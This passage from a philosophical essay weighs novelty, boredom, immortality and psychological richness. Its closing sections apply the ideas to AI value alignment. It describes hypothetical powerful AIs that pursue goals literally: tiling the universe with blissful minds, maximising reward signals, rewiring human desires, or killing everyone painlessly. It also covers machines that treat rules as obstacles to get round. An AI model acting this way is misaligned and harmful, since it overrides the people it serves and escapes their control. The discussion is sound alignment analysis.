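A harder example is somebody who has played the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and still loves it. One reader thought it would be a waste to give such people ever more complex games when they would be just as happy with the old one. Another suggested that these players notice finer details than others do, as he does when he rewatches *King Kong*. A third objected that if rewatching the same film counts as novelty, the word has lost its usual meaning.

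Some evidence suggests that repeated experiences contain more novelty than we expect. The psychologist Ed O'Brien (2019) found that people who revisited a museum exhibition or rewatched a film enjoyed it more than others predicted, partly because they noticed things they had missed. But these were second experiences, and the finding may not hold for the thousandth. The objector is right that Yudkowsky's claim is empty if any enjoyment of a repeated activity counts as proof that the person is learning something.

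Schmidhuber's idea helps here because we can check whether learning has stopped. If a woman always races alone on the same track, hasn't improved her lap times for five years, and still enjoys it, then her fun doesn't depend on learning. There are surely people like her, and many more who bowl every Thursday for thirty years without getting any better. But the bowlers may come mostly for the company, and friends always have new things to tell each other. So Hanson is probably right that people vary a lot in how much novelty they want and that many want less than Yudkowsky does, though that doesn't mean they would be content with none.

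### Is there enough to learn?

If a good life needs new things to learn, a very long one might run out of them. Yudkowsky's reply in *Complex Novelty* builds on his earlier argument that each step up in intelligence opens more problems than it closes. He argues that fun lies between trivial problems and impossible ones. As we learn, some problems become too easy to be fun, but others that were impossible become merely very hard. For instance, solving a Rubik's Cube makes it easier to invent group theory.

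He points out that the number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows like 2ᴺ. Only a tiny fraction are fun, but he thinks that even if the number of fun ones grew only like N², there would be far more than anyone could get through before wanting to move on.

How long the fun problems last also depends on how fast the larger mind solves them. If doubling a mind's size gives it four times as many fun problems but also lets it solve them four times as fast, the supply lasts no longer than before, and the mind has to keep growing to stay interested. By Yudkowsky's other calculations, it could grow tenfold only about 54 times before it had used every atom in the observable universe. If each stage lasts a million years, the mind would run out of room to grow after about 54 million years.

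A brain that stayed the same size would have a different problem, because its storage is limited. Schmidhuber estimated that half of a brain's synapses could store about 10⁵ bits of sensory input a second for 95 years (3 × 10⁹ seconds). Somebody who lived for thousands of years with such a brain would have to store less of what happened to her or forget some of it. Forgetting would make old things new to her again, but only in the way that the tennis player's finals are new.

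There may also be only so many insights as deep as the ones in the Rubik's Cube, and once we have them all, we will be left with facts like 845 times 109 is 92,105. Yudkowsky's answer uses the Busy Beaver numbers, the same sort of list that his imagined mathematician valued above the rest of the universe. They are defined using simple computers called Turing machines. Of the Turing machines that have N internal states and start with a blank memory, some run forever and others eventually stop. The Nth Busy Beaver number is the longest time that any of those that stop will run.

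The first four Busy Beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky gave the fifth as probably 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved this correct in 2024. For the sixth he cited a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹, and mathematicians have since raised that bound far beyond what ordinary scientific notation can express.

No single program can compute the whole list. If one could, we could tell whether any given machine would ever stop by running it for as long as the longest-running machine of its size that does stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Yudkowsky infers that each new record-holder must be doing something that no summary of the earlier ones would cover, and that a mind with unlimited time would therefore have an endless series of insights, none of which reduced to those before it. He calls this suggestive and doesn't claim it is conclusive.

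The argument does show that there is no end of things to find out, but the worry was that things worth knowing might run out. Any fixed set of axioms settles only finitely many of the numbers, so a mathematician who kept going would need new principles, and eventually a mind large enough to hold them. She would also have to care about the answers. Yudkowsky concedes that a life spent on the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines doesn't sound like an endless adventure, and one reader could see no difference between the nth irrelevant mathematical problem and the nth table leg.

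The same reader raised a problem that would come sooner. If people learn to copy insights from one brain to another, an insight will be a real discovery only for the first person to have it. Everyone else could still learn the slow way, but only by pretending that the fast way didn't exist. A billion people would then share one supply of discoveries, which might run short long before a single person's own supply would.

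### The Makropulos case

Philosophers had argued about endless boredom for decades before this. The English philosopher Bernard Williams began the modern debate with "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay named after a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes a potion that keeps her at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. By then she is cold, withdrawn and indifferent to everything, and she refuses to take it again and dies. Williams thought that any of us would end up like her, and his argument goes roughly like this:

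1. An endless life is worth wanting only if I am the person who lives it.
2. It must also offer something to the aims that I have now.
3. If my character stays the same, an endless life will eventually bore me.
4. If my character changes enough to prevent this, the life will no longer offer anything to my present aims.
5. So no endless life is worth wanting.

The requirement that I be the one who lives the life is hard to object to. The requirement about present aims depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Ruth wants a warm coat next winter only on the assumption that she will be alive to feel the cold. Her desire to play the Bach suite, by contrast, gives her a reason to be alive next winter. Williams called desires like this categorical, and thought that a person who had lost them all would have nothing to live for. So Ruth shouldn't be much attracted to a future in which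 she is healthy but cares about nothing she cares about now.

Most critics have attacked the claim that a fixed character leads to boredom. Williams thought that everything that could happen to a woman like Elina and make sense to her had already happened. But a character consists of general dispositions, like a scientist's habit of following the evidence. A generous and curious person can be generous to new people and curious about new subjects for a very long time without becoming someone else. Elina also had troubles unrelated to running out of experiences. She had to keep changing her name, and everyone she loved grew old and died. We can't tell from her story whether a woman whose friends had also taken the potion would have been bored.

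Williams's worry about change also seems too strong, because it would count against ordinary ageing. A twenty-year-old student may care about little except politics and her band, and by sixty she may care mostly about her grandchildren and her allotment. She still has good reason at twenty to want to reach sixty. Over ten thousand years she would change much more, and at twenty she might have no interest in the person she would be at the end. But if at every age she has good reason to want the next hundred years, no age is a good time for her to die.

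### Pleasures that come back

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) by distinguishing two kinds of pleasure. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, so a man who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he can may be delighted at the top and have no wish to do it again. Others are repeatable, such as good food, sex, music and, for some people, prayer. We would tire of these if we had them without a break, but the desire returns if we space them out. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* made the same point about eating strawberries every six months. The second time may not match the first, but there is no obvious reason for the tenth to be worse than the ninth.

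If Fischer is right, a person needs many repeatable pleasures and some sense of when to have them to escape boredom, but not an endless supply of new things. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's view that whatever has stopped teaching us anything is boring, since people can enjoy a strawberry without learning anything from it.

Defenders of Williams can reply that strawberries are nice if you're already alive but don't give anyone a reason to stay alive. That seems right about strawberries, but less obviously right about music or making love to someone you have loved for a century. Williams also wrote that not being bored can be a sign that a person isn't noticing or reflecting enough. The aliens with their video game are never bored, so not being bored can't be enough to make an endless life good. Fischer needs the pleasures to be worth having as well as repeatable, and most of the ones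 on his list are.

In "Immortality without Boredom" (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa distinguished situational boredom, which is boredom with something in particular, such as a long lecture, from habitual boredom, which is boredom with more or less everything. Elina's boredom is habitual. Repetition readily explains situational boredom, which ends when you do something else. But Bortolotti and Nagasawa argued from psychological research that habitual boredom has more to do with the person than with how often she has repeated her experiences. If so, Williams hasn't shown that anyone who lives long enough must become habitually bored. However, the people in that research had lived for less than a century, so it is weak evidence about people who live for thousands of years.

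Fischer returned to the subject in *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life* (2020), where he distinguishes two senses of immortality. A truly immortal person can't die, while a medically immortal person doesn't age or fall ill but can still be killed. The difference matters a good deal to the risk of boredom. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of falling into permanent boredom every thousand years. The chance that this has happened is 63% after 100,000 years, and after a million it is almost certain. For someone who can't die, even this small risk would be an excellent reason to refuse the potion.

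A medically immortal person could choose to stop living, and so could Elina, who had to decide whether to take the potion again. Williams also argued that death is a misfortune for anyone who still has something to live for. Even if he was right that everyone would eventually get bored, that would be a reason to want the option of dying, but not to refuse the first three hundred years.

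## The interesting life and psychological richness

A person is unlikely to run out of things to learn in eighty years, but her life can still be dull. Over the past decade the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, the philosopher Lorraine Besser and their colleagues have argued that an interesting life, which they call psychologically rich, is good in its own way, even when it is neither happy nor meaningful. *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) defines such a life as one with a variety of interesting and perspective-changing experiences.

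A happy life, as they describe it, is comfortable, enjoyable and stable. A meaningful life has purpose and coherence, and seems significant to the person living it. (Wolf also requires that the purpose be worthy.) Either kind of life can be monotonous. A couple who spend every summer at the same lake may be very happy, and a man who has looked after his disabled brother in the same way for thirty years may have no doubt what his life is for, but both lives may contain few surprises.

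Their main example of a life that is psychologically rich and nothing else is Renée, from Muriel Barbery's novel *The Elegance of the Hedgehog*. She is a widow with little money who works as the concierge of a Paris apartment building and complains of the "pointlessness of my existence". But reading *Anna Karenina* and poetry makes her feel envy, grief and joy. The example is imperfect. Besser and Oishi (2020) write in *The psychologically rich life* that Renée finds purpose in her job. A novelist can also give a lonely widow a more absorbing inner life than most lonely widows have.

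Novelty alone doesn't make a life psychologically rich. Besser and Oishi describe a student who went to her first professional wrestling show expecting fake violence. She laughed, winced and felt outraged, learned that the wrestlers do a lot of charity work, and changed her opinion of them. Another student saw a man studying shirtless in a shared lounge, though it wasn't particularly hot. This was new and slightly mysterious, but it didn't move her or change how she saw anything, so it added no richness to her life. Besser and Oishi don't apply this test strictly, since they also count sappy films and people-watching as sources of richness.

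### Measuring a rich life

Oishi and colleagues wrote 82 statements about rich lives, cut them to 36, and kept the 17 whose answers correlated most strongly with one another. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Examples from *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* are "My life has been full of unique, unusual experiences" and "I often feel bored with my life"; agreeing with the second lowers the richness score. Students' scores were stable over two weeks (a correlation of 0.80) and agreed moderately with ratings by people who knew them (0.35), about as well as scores for other kinds of well-being do.

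The table shows how closely richness went with other things in the two largest samples.

| Correlation of richness with | 1,562 Americans | 553 Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Sense of meaning | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Pleasant feelings | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Unpleasant feelings | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Openness to experience | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Richness is therefore different from satisfaction and meaning, but people who have one tend to have the others. If the American scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people whose lives are richer than average are, like Renée, less satisfied than average.

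Besser and Oishi draw a stronger conclusion from a survey of 583 students, who rated how well 15 words such as "comfortable", "purposeful" and "interesting" described their lives. The answers fitted three clusters of words much better than one or two. They say this shows that some students led happy lives, others meaningful lives and others rich ones. But the analysis grouped words rather than students, so the same student could have a life that was happy, meaningful and rich. Marks in French and mathematics might also form separate clusters, even if many pupils were good at both.

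They also had assistants rate the lives in more than 100 *New York Times* obituaries. The richer lives seemed slightly less happy (−0.26), although people who describe their own lives as rich usually say they are happier. The assistants were judging strangers partly by how dramatic their lives had been, and they may have assumed that people who had gone through divorces or disasters were miserable.

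The questionnaire may also measure more than one thing. Among the American adults, answers to its four negatively worded statements were only weakly related to answers to the rest, so Oishi and colleagues also offer a 12-statement version without them. In *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, Zhao, Davey and Wan (2024) gave the full version to 1,794 high school students and found two factors, where Oishi's team had proposed one.

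### What makes a life richer

Oishi and Erin Westgate brought much of this research together in *A psychologically rich life* (2021), which proposes that richness has its own causes. Study abroad is the clearest example. Besser and Oishi report that 43 American students who spent a semester abroad began with about the same richness scores as 100 who stayed on campus. By the end, the travellers scored higher, but their life satisfaction and sense of meaning hadn't changed.

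This is good evidence that the questionnaire works, but weaker evidence that the travellers were better off. A student who has just spent four months in Peru will naturally agree more strongly that she has had unusual experiences. We can conclude that this benefited her only if we already think unusual experiences are good for people.

In a two-week diary study of 203 students, days with more free time were more satisfying but less psychologically rich. A short trip was the best sign of a rich day, and a party was the best sign of both a satisfying day and a meaningful one. Parties probably didn't give the students a purpose in life, so daily ratings of meaning may mostly reflect whether the day went well.

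People who are open to new experiences tend to have psychologically richer lives, though they are hardly more satisfied than others. *Differing worldviews* describes openness as the strongest predictor of richness, but extraversion is slightly stronger in the table above. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Oishi and Westgate found that people with rich lives lean liberal, while people with happy or meaningful lives lean conservative. In the questionnaire study, however, Americans' richness scores were almost uncorrelated with their politics.

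Among Americans aged 18 to 90, richness had practically no correlation with age (0.02), even though the questionnaire asks what a person's life has been like so far. If richness simply built up over a lifetime, it would have an advantage over pleasure, because a trip to Peru would still count after the thrill had faded. But old people should then score much higher than young ones. Perhaps people compare themselves with others of their own age, or mainly think about the last few years.

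Oishi and Cha (2026), in *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, looked for the emotions that best distinguish happy, meaningful and psychologically rich lives. Psychological richness was associated with passion, delight and grief in a study of 158 people, and with thrill, compassion and grief in another of 435. Only grief appeared in both studies, and it is not usually a reason to call a life happy. Its link to richness makes sense if richness comes partly from caring about people one can lose.

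### Which life people would choose

In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked 3,728 people in the United States, Japan, Korea, India, Norway, Singapore, Portugal, Germany and Angola which of the three lives they would ideally want if they could have only one.

| Kind of life | Lowest share choosing it | Highest share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
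| Meaningful | 14.2% (Korea) | 38.5% (Singapore) |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

The happy life came first everywhere. The rich life usually came last, though not in Korea, where Quartz gives its share as 16%.

Oishi and colleagues also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. These shares are much higher than in the direct question, but they may not show that people want richness more than they admit. If everyone had picked one of the three answers at random, a third would have said richer. People also tend to regret what they didn't do, such as moving to a new city, and it is easy to imagine those things as adventures and forget the drawbacks.

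In *Life in Three Dimensions* (2025), Oishi turns the regret study into advice. In an extract in *The Psychologist* (2025), he says that anyone wondering whether to stay or go should ask, "Would I regret if I stayed?" This question is useful for somebody who is too cautious, but somebody thinking of leaving a decent job or marriage should also ask whether she would regret going.

Besser and Oishi argue that if people choose a rich life, and even prefer it to the alternatives, that is important evidence that it is good. By that standard the evidence for happiness is several times stronger, which they can accept, since they think happy lives are good too. But a forced choice is a poor measure of how much people value something. Suppose everyone cared about happiness, meaning and richness in the proportions 40, 35 and 25. Nobody would choose the rich life, even though richness made up a quarter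 of what everyone cared about. The question also didn't say how unhappy the rich life would be, so we can't tell how much comfort the people who chose it would give up.

What the answers show about value depends on one's theory of well-being. They matter directly to a desire theorist, at least if people would give the same answers after trying each life. An objective-list theorist can treat them as a clue to what is good, but a whole culture can share a mistake. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* presents the wish to maximise happiness as a peculiarity of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A hedonist would ignore which life people chose and ask how they feel once they are living it.

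The survey is better evidence about what people want, and it counts against the idea that everyone is really after excitement. The rich life sounds the most exciting of the three, yet in every country more than four in five people chose one of the others. About half or more chose the happy life, which the researchers associate with comfort and stability. This fits Tsai's finding about how many people would rather feel calm. Ferriss could fairly reply that a rich life needn't be exciting, as Renée shows when she reads in her lodge, and that some people who chose the happy life may have imagined an exciting one. But he would still need some evidence that the rest are wrong about what they want.

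### Is the interesting good in itself?

Besser and Oishi claim that interesting experiences are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure, achievement or meaning. Besser defended the claim at greater length in her book *The Art of the Interesting* (2024). In a piece for her publisher, Hachette Book Group, she wrote that the value of the interesting makes psychological richness good in itself.

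Besser (2023), in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, imagines two women who read the same biography of the novelist Jack Kerouac. Ingrid, who had a sheltered upbringing, is enthralled, and plans to read nine more. Anna has to force herself to finish, and remembers only that he abandoned his daughter. The book is the same, so "interesting" must describe what happens between a reader and a book. Besser thinks it always involves the same feeling of an awakened mind, whether the subject is philosophy, trees or what goes on in her dog's head. (Schmidhuber's formula also makes interest depend on the observer, but he ties it to learning, and Besser doesn't.)

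Besser argues that we know the interesting is good in the same way we know pleasure is good. If somebody asks why pleasure is good for us, we can say little except that it feels good, and she thinks the same is true of interest. Having been interested, we want more, and she takes this desire as a sign of value, though not as proof. She doesn't claim that interest outweighs everything else, or that everybody should care about it equally.

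The appeal to desire is weaker than it looks, because people can want something strongly without getting much from it, as the Parkinson's patients with sudden urges to gamble did. A driver who slows down to stare at a crash also feels a strong pull, but it isn't obvious that staring does him any good. Besser would have to say that it does him some if he finds it interesting. She accepts this for a reader fascinated by the murders that Charles Manson ordered, and in Besser (2023), *Engagement, Experience, and Value*, even for an axe-murderer fascinated by the chase. The murderer benefits, but moral reasons and probably his other interests far outweigh the benefit. This is less shocking than it sounds, because a hedonist says the same about a murderer who enjoys himself.

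We can test the claim only by removing everything else that interest brings. Besser and Oishi describe a programmer, Natalya, who follows her curiosity instead of booking hotels and sometimes ends up in seedy motels. A hedonist can say that the motels make good stories later. A referee gave Besser a better case: a person with Alzheimer's disease who reads the same book every day and finds it just as interesting each time. She won't tell anyone about it or use what she learned. Besser replies that this reader's experience may be as interesting as a philosopher's new project, and equally valuable in that respect. Most people would probably agree that the reading is good for her, but they may be imagining that she enjoys it.

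The example also shows that interest and richness differ. Besser says that the benefit of an interesting experience begins and ends with the experience. If so, ten thousand mornings with one book are worth as much as ten thousand mornings with different books, provided they are equally interesting. But the definition of a rich life includes variety and lasting changes of perspective. The value of interest explains why these matter only insofar as most people would lose interest without them. So either variety is only a means to interest, or a rich life contains some further good that Besser hasn't identified.

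### Is interest a kind of pleasure?

Interest is at least partly distinct from enjoyment. Oishi and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Paul Silvia, in which people found complex and unfamiliar paintings, poems and shapes more interesting than simple ones, but less enjoyable. The complex paintings may still have been fairly enjoyable, though, so this doesn't show that anything can be interesting without being pleasant at all.

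Whether the interesting is a rival to pleasure depends on what "pleasure" means. Besser has in mind a particular feeling, like the one we get from the smell of jasmine, and many interesting experiences don't have it. But Sidgwick counted any feeling as pleasure if the person having it takes it to be desirable. Besser holds that we experience the interesting as valuable, so on Sidgwick's definition she has found a neglected kind of pleasure, not a rival to it. The American philosopher Chris Heathwood reaches a similar result by defining a pleasure as an experience that one wants for its own sake while having it. Besser and Oishi reply that people want interesting experiences because those experiences are already valuable. That is reasonable, but Heathwood could say that wanting them is what makes them valuable.

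The difficult cases are those in which a person is gripped by an experience but doesn't welcome it. Suppose a juror hears three days of evidence about a murder. She notices every detail, thinks about it all night, and badly wants to stop. Neither Sidgwick nor Heathwood would call this pleasure. If the experience is good for her anyway, Besser has identified a good distinct from pleasure.

Her own account makes this hard to say. Barbara Montero raised the similar case of obsessive thoughts, which occupy people's minds without seeming valuable to them. Besser answers that such thoughts are intrusive and unwanted, so they don't count as engagement, which has to be willing. By the same reasoning, the juror isn't having an interesting experience. But if an experience is interesting only when we welcome it, it is hard to find one that Sidgwick wouldn't call a pleasure. Neera Badhwar raises a related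 objection in *Do All Interesting Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?*, where she challenges Besser's view that an interesting experience can benefit a patient without any positive resonance.

Natalya's sad films are a more promising example for Besser, because she chooses them and the sadness is real. A hedonist has to say either that she enjoys being sad or that she would be better off with a comedy. Neither answer is very convincing, and anyone who rejects both has some reason to think that feeling good isn't all that makes an evening worthwhile. Adding interest to a theory of well-being would be a fairly modest change, because interest is still an experience. An experience machine could provide as much of it as anyone liked, so people who refuse the machine must have some other reason.

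### Can a life be too interesting?

Besser and Oishi allow that unpleasant feelings, such as the sadness of reading about the Holocaust, can make an experience richer. But they add that living through it in a concentration camp is different, because enough pain prevents a person from experiencing any richness. Besser later says the same about terror, which she thinks leaves the mind unable to engage.

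That is convenient for the theory, but it is a claim about psychology and probably has exceptions. Some war reporters, for example, seem frightened and fascinated at once. A safer claim is that an experience can be interesting and still be terrible for the person having it, because the suffering outweighs the interest. Besser can say this too, because she recognises several kinds of value.

Her view is also hard to reconcile with one of the original reasons for studying richness. Oishi and colleagues wanted to describe a good life for people who aren't lucky enough to have a happy one, such as Syrians living through the civil war. *An Infectious Silver Lining*, a paper on recovery from COVID, makes the same case for people whose circumstances rule out both happiness and meaning. But if terror destroys interest, people under bombardment have less chance of a rich life than anyone else. Renée's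 example is more helpful to people who are poor or lonely but safe. Even for them, it would be wrong to treat a rich life as a substitute for money or company that somebody could give them.

A life can be interesting to other people without being interesting to live, and the two are easy to confuse. Renée gets a great deal from reading *Anna Karenina*, but Anna herself dies by suicide. The questionnaire asks people whether their life would make a good movie and whether it has been dramatic, though the shorter version drops the statement about drama. Answers to these statements can reflect how interesting a life would be to watch rather than to live, and obituaries have the same problem.

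## Choosing a target for a whole future

Someone who chooses a life because it would make a good film will probably find out within a few years if it is miserable to live, and she can then do something else. Most people around her will have chosen differently. A mistaken target is much more dangerous when someone pursues it with enough power to redesign the world and the minds in it, because everyone has to live with the result and there may be no one left who wants to change it.

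Such power can also separate goods that normally come together. At present a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all help a poor family in much the same way, with money, medicine and schooling. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that this agreement depends on our circumstances. A civilisation that could design minds could give them bliss without friendship, or satisfy all their preferences without giving them much pleasure. The three theorists would then recommend very different futures.

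### A budget of a thousand units

Suppose a planner has 1,000 units of energy, and each unit can support one mind for a year. The mind could stay in a state of bliss that never changes. It could play the most exciting game possible, forget it and play it again. Or it could live a varied life, with friends, work and some bad days.

| Use of one unit | Happiness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Static bliss | 10 | 0 |
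| The best game | 5 | 9 |
| A varied life | 3 | 2 |

A planner who maximises total happiness will put all 1,000 units into bliss, for a total of 10,000. The thousandth unit of bliss adds as much as the first, so moving a unit to a varied life always loses 7 points. A planner who maximises excitement will put everything into the game, for a total of 9,000. The highest-scoring option gets everything however small its lead, so the first planner would still fund only bliss if varied lives scored 9.9 for happiness instead of 3.

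A planner that values both happiness and excitement but simply adds them up will still devote the whole future to one option. With equal weights, the game scores 14, bliss 10 and a varied life 5, so the planner chooses only the game. If happiness counts double, bliss beats the game by 20 to 19, and the planner chooses only bliss. Changing the weights replaces the whole future, and neither version includes any varied lives.

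The best future includes variety again if repeated experiences are worth less and less. Suppose that devoting n units to one kind of life produces value equal to its happiness score times √n, so that four times the units produce only twice the value. For simplicity, this example leaves out the game and assumes that varied lives come in 100 kinds.

| Plan | Total happiness | Value with diminishing returns |
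|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 units on bliss | 10,000 | 316 |
| 10 units on each kind of varied life | 3,000 | 949 |
| 100 units on bliss and 9 on each kind of varied life | 3,700 | 1,000 |

The last plan is the best possible under this rule, because another unit would add about half a point wherever the planner spent it.

Under this rule, the value of the bliss diminishes even though the feeling doesn't. Ordinary people tire of things, so a hedonist has good reason to offer them variety, but a planner who can edit minds could remove the tiredness. A hedonist would then have no reason to think the thousandth unit of bliss is worth less than the first. It seems unfair, too, to discount somebody's happiness because a stranger in another galaxy feels the same way. And few people would accept the same rule for pain, since the millionth victim of an identical torture matters as much as the first.

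The returns also have to diminish steeply. If the value rises with n^0.9 instead of √n, doubling the spending on one kind of life gives 87% more value instead of 41% more. The best plan is then to spend over 99.9% of the budget on bliss. The planner must also decide what counts as a different kind of life. Otherwise, she could get the full reward for variety by creating blissful minds that differ only in trivial ways, such as their wallpaper.

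Some philosophers doubt that two perfect copies of an experience count as more than one. If they are right, even a hedonist has no reason to make exact copies of a happy experience, though she could still add value by varying each one slightly. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two identical brains contain twice as much experience as one. This seems more plausible, because it would be strange if your headache stopped mattering when somebody else had exactly the same one.

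### Losing one part of value

Leaving variety out of the target is a small omission with a very large effect. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that there are several omissions like this. He thinks a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morals in detail, along with "metamorals", roughly the standards by which we revise our morals. He gives three examples of a mind that shares nearly all our values.

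- **It lacks boredom.** It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, rather like the aliens with their video game.
- **It values feelings but not what they are about.** It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.
- **It doesn't value experience.** It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

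*Complexity of value*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, distinguishes two claims. The first is that value is complex, meaning that a few simple rules can't sum up what we care about. The second is that value is fragile, meaning that losing a small part of the full set of rules could give a result most of us would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Value could be complex without being fragile, just as a stew with thirty ingredients can still be good without one of them.

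Yudkowsky says only that more than one part of human values is essential, though his phone number analogy implies that every part is. A future without jokes would be sadder than ours, but hardly worthless. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he suggests that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that a good future must inherit human morals in detail, although he also calls drawing up such a short list "a fool's errand".

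In the example with diminishing returns, a future of nothing but bliss is worth 316 out of a possible 1,000, so leaving out variety loses about two thirds of the value. If there were a million kinds of varied life instead of a hundred, the uniform future would keep only about 0.3% of the possible value, whatever the budget. How fragile value is therefore depends on how much we think is valuable in life besides the one state that fills the future, and a hedonist who thinks nothing else is valuable will say that nothing has been lost.

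### The genie that does what it is told

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) applies this worry to an AI that could improve itself until nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They ask readers to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. If nobody has a set ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it.

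They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. In one story, a golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it has enormous power but no common sense, so it takes instructions literally and carries them out by efficient methods that nobody expected. Several simple goals turn out badly when it pursues them.

| The genie's goal | What it might do |
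|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with tiny minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible |
| Maximise pleasure in human brains | Alter our brains so that lying motionless on the ground feels wonderful |
| Maximise reward signals | Build trillions of small minds that each set their reward to the highest number they can |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
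| Satisfy as many human desires as possible | Rewire us to want nothing except to lie on the ground |

The last row is a problem for desire theorists who thought their theory avoided the experience machine objection. Desires conflict, both between people and within each person, so changing them is easier than satisfying them. In Muehlhauser and Helm's view, adding rules doesn't help much, because a powerful enough machine would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle and find a way round it. A rule inside its goals, such as "do not harm humans", would need an exact definition of harm.

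They also cite psychological evidence that people couldn't write down what they want. In one experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), men pointed to whichever of two women's faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, and some praised a smile although the woman they had actually picked looked solemn. This is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their preferences, but weaker evidence that the preferences are complex, since someone could want something simple and still be wrong about why.

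The genie is now a better model of an AI's power than of how it interprets requests. Companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, and these systems usually understand that a person who asks for a clean dish wants to keep the dish. But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether a very intelligent machine would notice that its goal was wrong and rewrite it. The machine would have to judge the goal by some standard, and if it pursues only reward signals, it has no other standard to use.

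### Is a uniform future so bad?

Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of these futures that pleasure isn't the only thing we value. A convinced hedonist can accept that this is true of most people and still think the universe of tiny blissful minds would be excellent. An outside observer would see copies, but none of the minds is bored, and each has the best experience there could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if only conscious experience matters, a future of people leading rich and varied lives might be "a tremendous waste of resources" that could have supported happier minds.

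In the example, the planner who splits the budget between bliss and varied lives produces 6,300 fewer points of happiness than the planner who chooses only bliss. A hedonist can fairly ask who benefits, since the people in the varied lives would have felt far better as blissful minds, and the differences between their lives are no consolation to any of them.

Hedonists can add that our distaste may be parochial, because people have often been disgusted by ways of living that harmed nobody. Mass_Driver, the LessWrong reader who would enter an experience machine, was troubled by the treatment of the lower castes in *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented society. But his only thought about the entertained and secure upper castes was "Awesome! Can't wait." Yudkowsky can't easily dismiss him, because Yudkowsky also expects a better world to shock us, which means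 that our shock at a world doesn't prove it is worse.

Yudkowsky answers the charge of parochialism in *Value is Fragile*. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but if machines with arbitrary goals take over, he expects something dull, such as a universe of paperclips. The wish for a wonderful and alien future is itself a human value, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't share it.

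This is a good answer to somebody who would welcome any future at all, but hedonists have a standard, and a future full of paperclips doesn't meet it. Hedonists and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about the uniform future for the same reason they disagree about the experience machine. The larger scale mostly makes our intuitions less reliable. We can't picture a trillion trillion happy minds, so we picture one, imagine watching it for an hour, and find it tedious. But the scale also makes a mistake more serious. Someone who is 80% sure of hedonism might reasonably enter the machine herself, but should hesitate to put everyone else in it forever.

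### Many requirements at once

Fun theory's alternative is a set of requirements that must all be met, rather than one quantity to maximize. *31 Laws of Fun* ends by leaving "the simultaneous solution of all these design requirements" to the reader. A world with plenty of novelty but no lasting friendships would fail, and more novelty wouldn't make up for it. Several of the laws concern how good things come about, which a planner who counts only good feelings would ignore.

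One of these laws is that people should live by their own strength. Our ancestors strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while futuristic utopias tend to offer more and more buttons that do things nobody understands. Yudkowsky asks what people could do for themselves, with their own minds and bodies or with tools they know how to build, and wants them to become more formidable over time. The planner's blissful minds can't do anything and never become more capable.

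Under another law, nobody should choreograph people's lives, even kindly. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. If you had been going to do nothing, it would have predicted that and given you the full million. So although you seem to have done 99.975% of the work, you would have ended up with a million dollars either way.

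Now suppose the AI gives you $1,000,000 as a general policy, and you then earn $999,750. It has given you 4,000 times as much, yet Yudkowsky thinks it has interfered less with your life, because every dollar you earn now makes you a dollar richer. One commenter objected that your choices matter in the first case too, since they determine whether you earn a fortune or receive one while idle. That is true, and many people would care about the difference, but someone who was trying to get rich, not just keep busy, would have reason to feel that her efforts were pointless.

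Yudkowsky bases his proposed solution on the law. He learned that judges follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can plan their lives around it. He suggests that a powerful AI could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, without steering anyone in particular. He added in a comment that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

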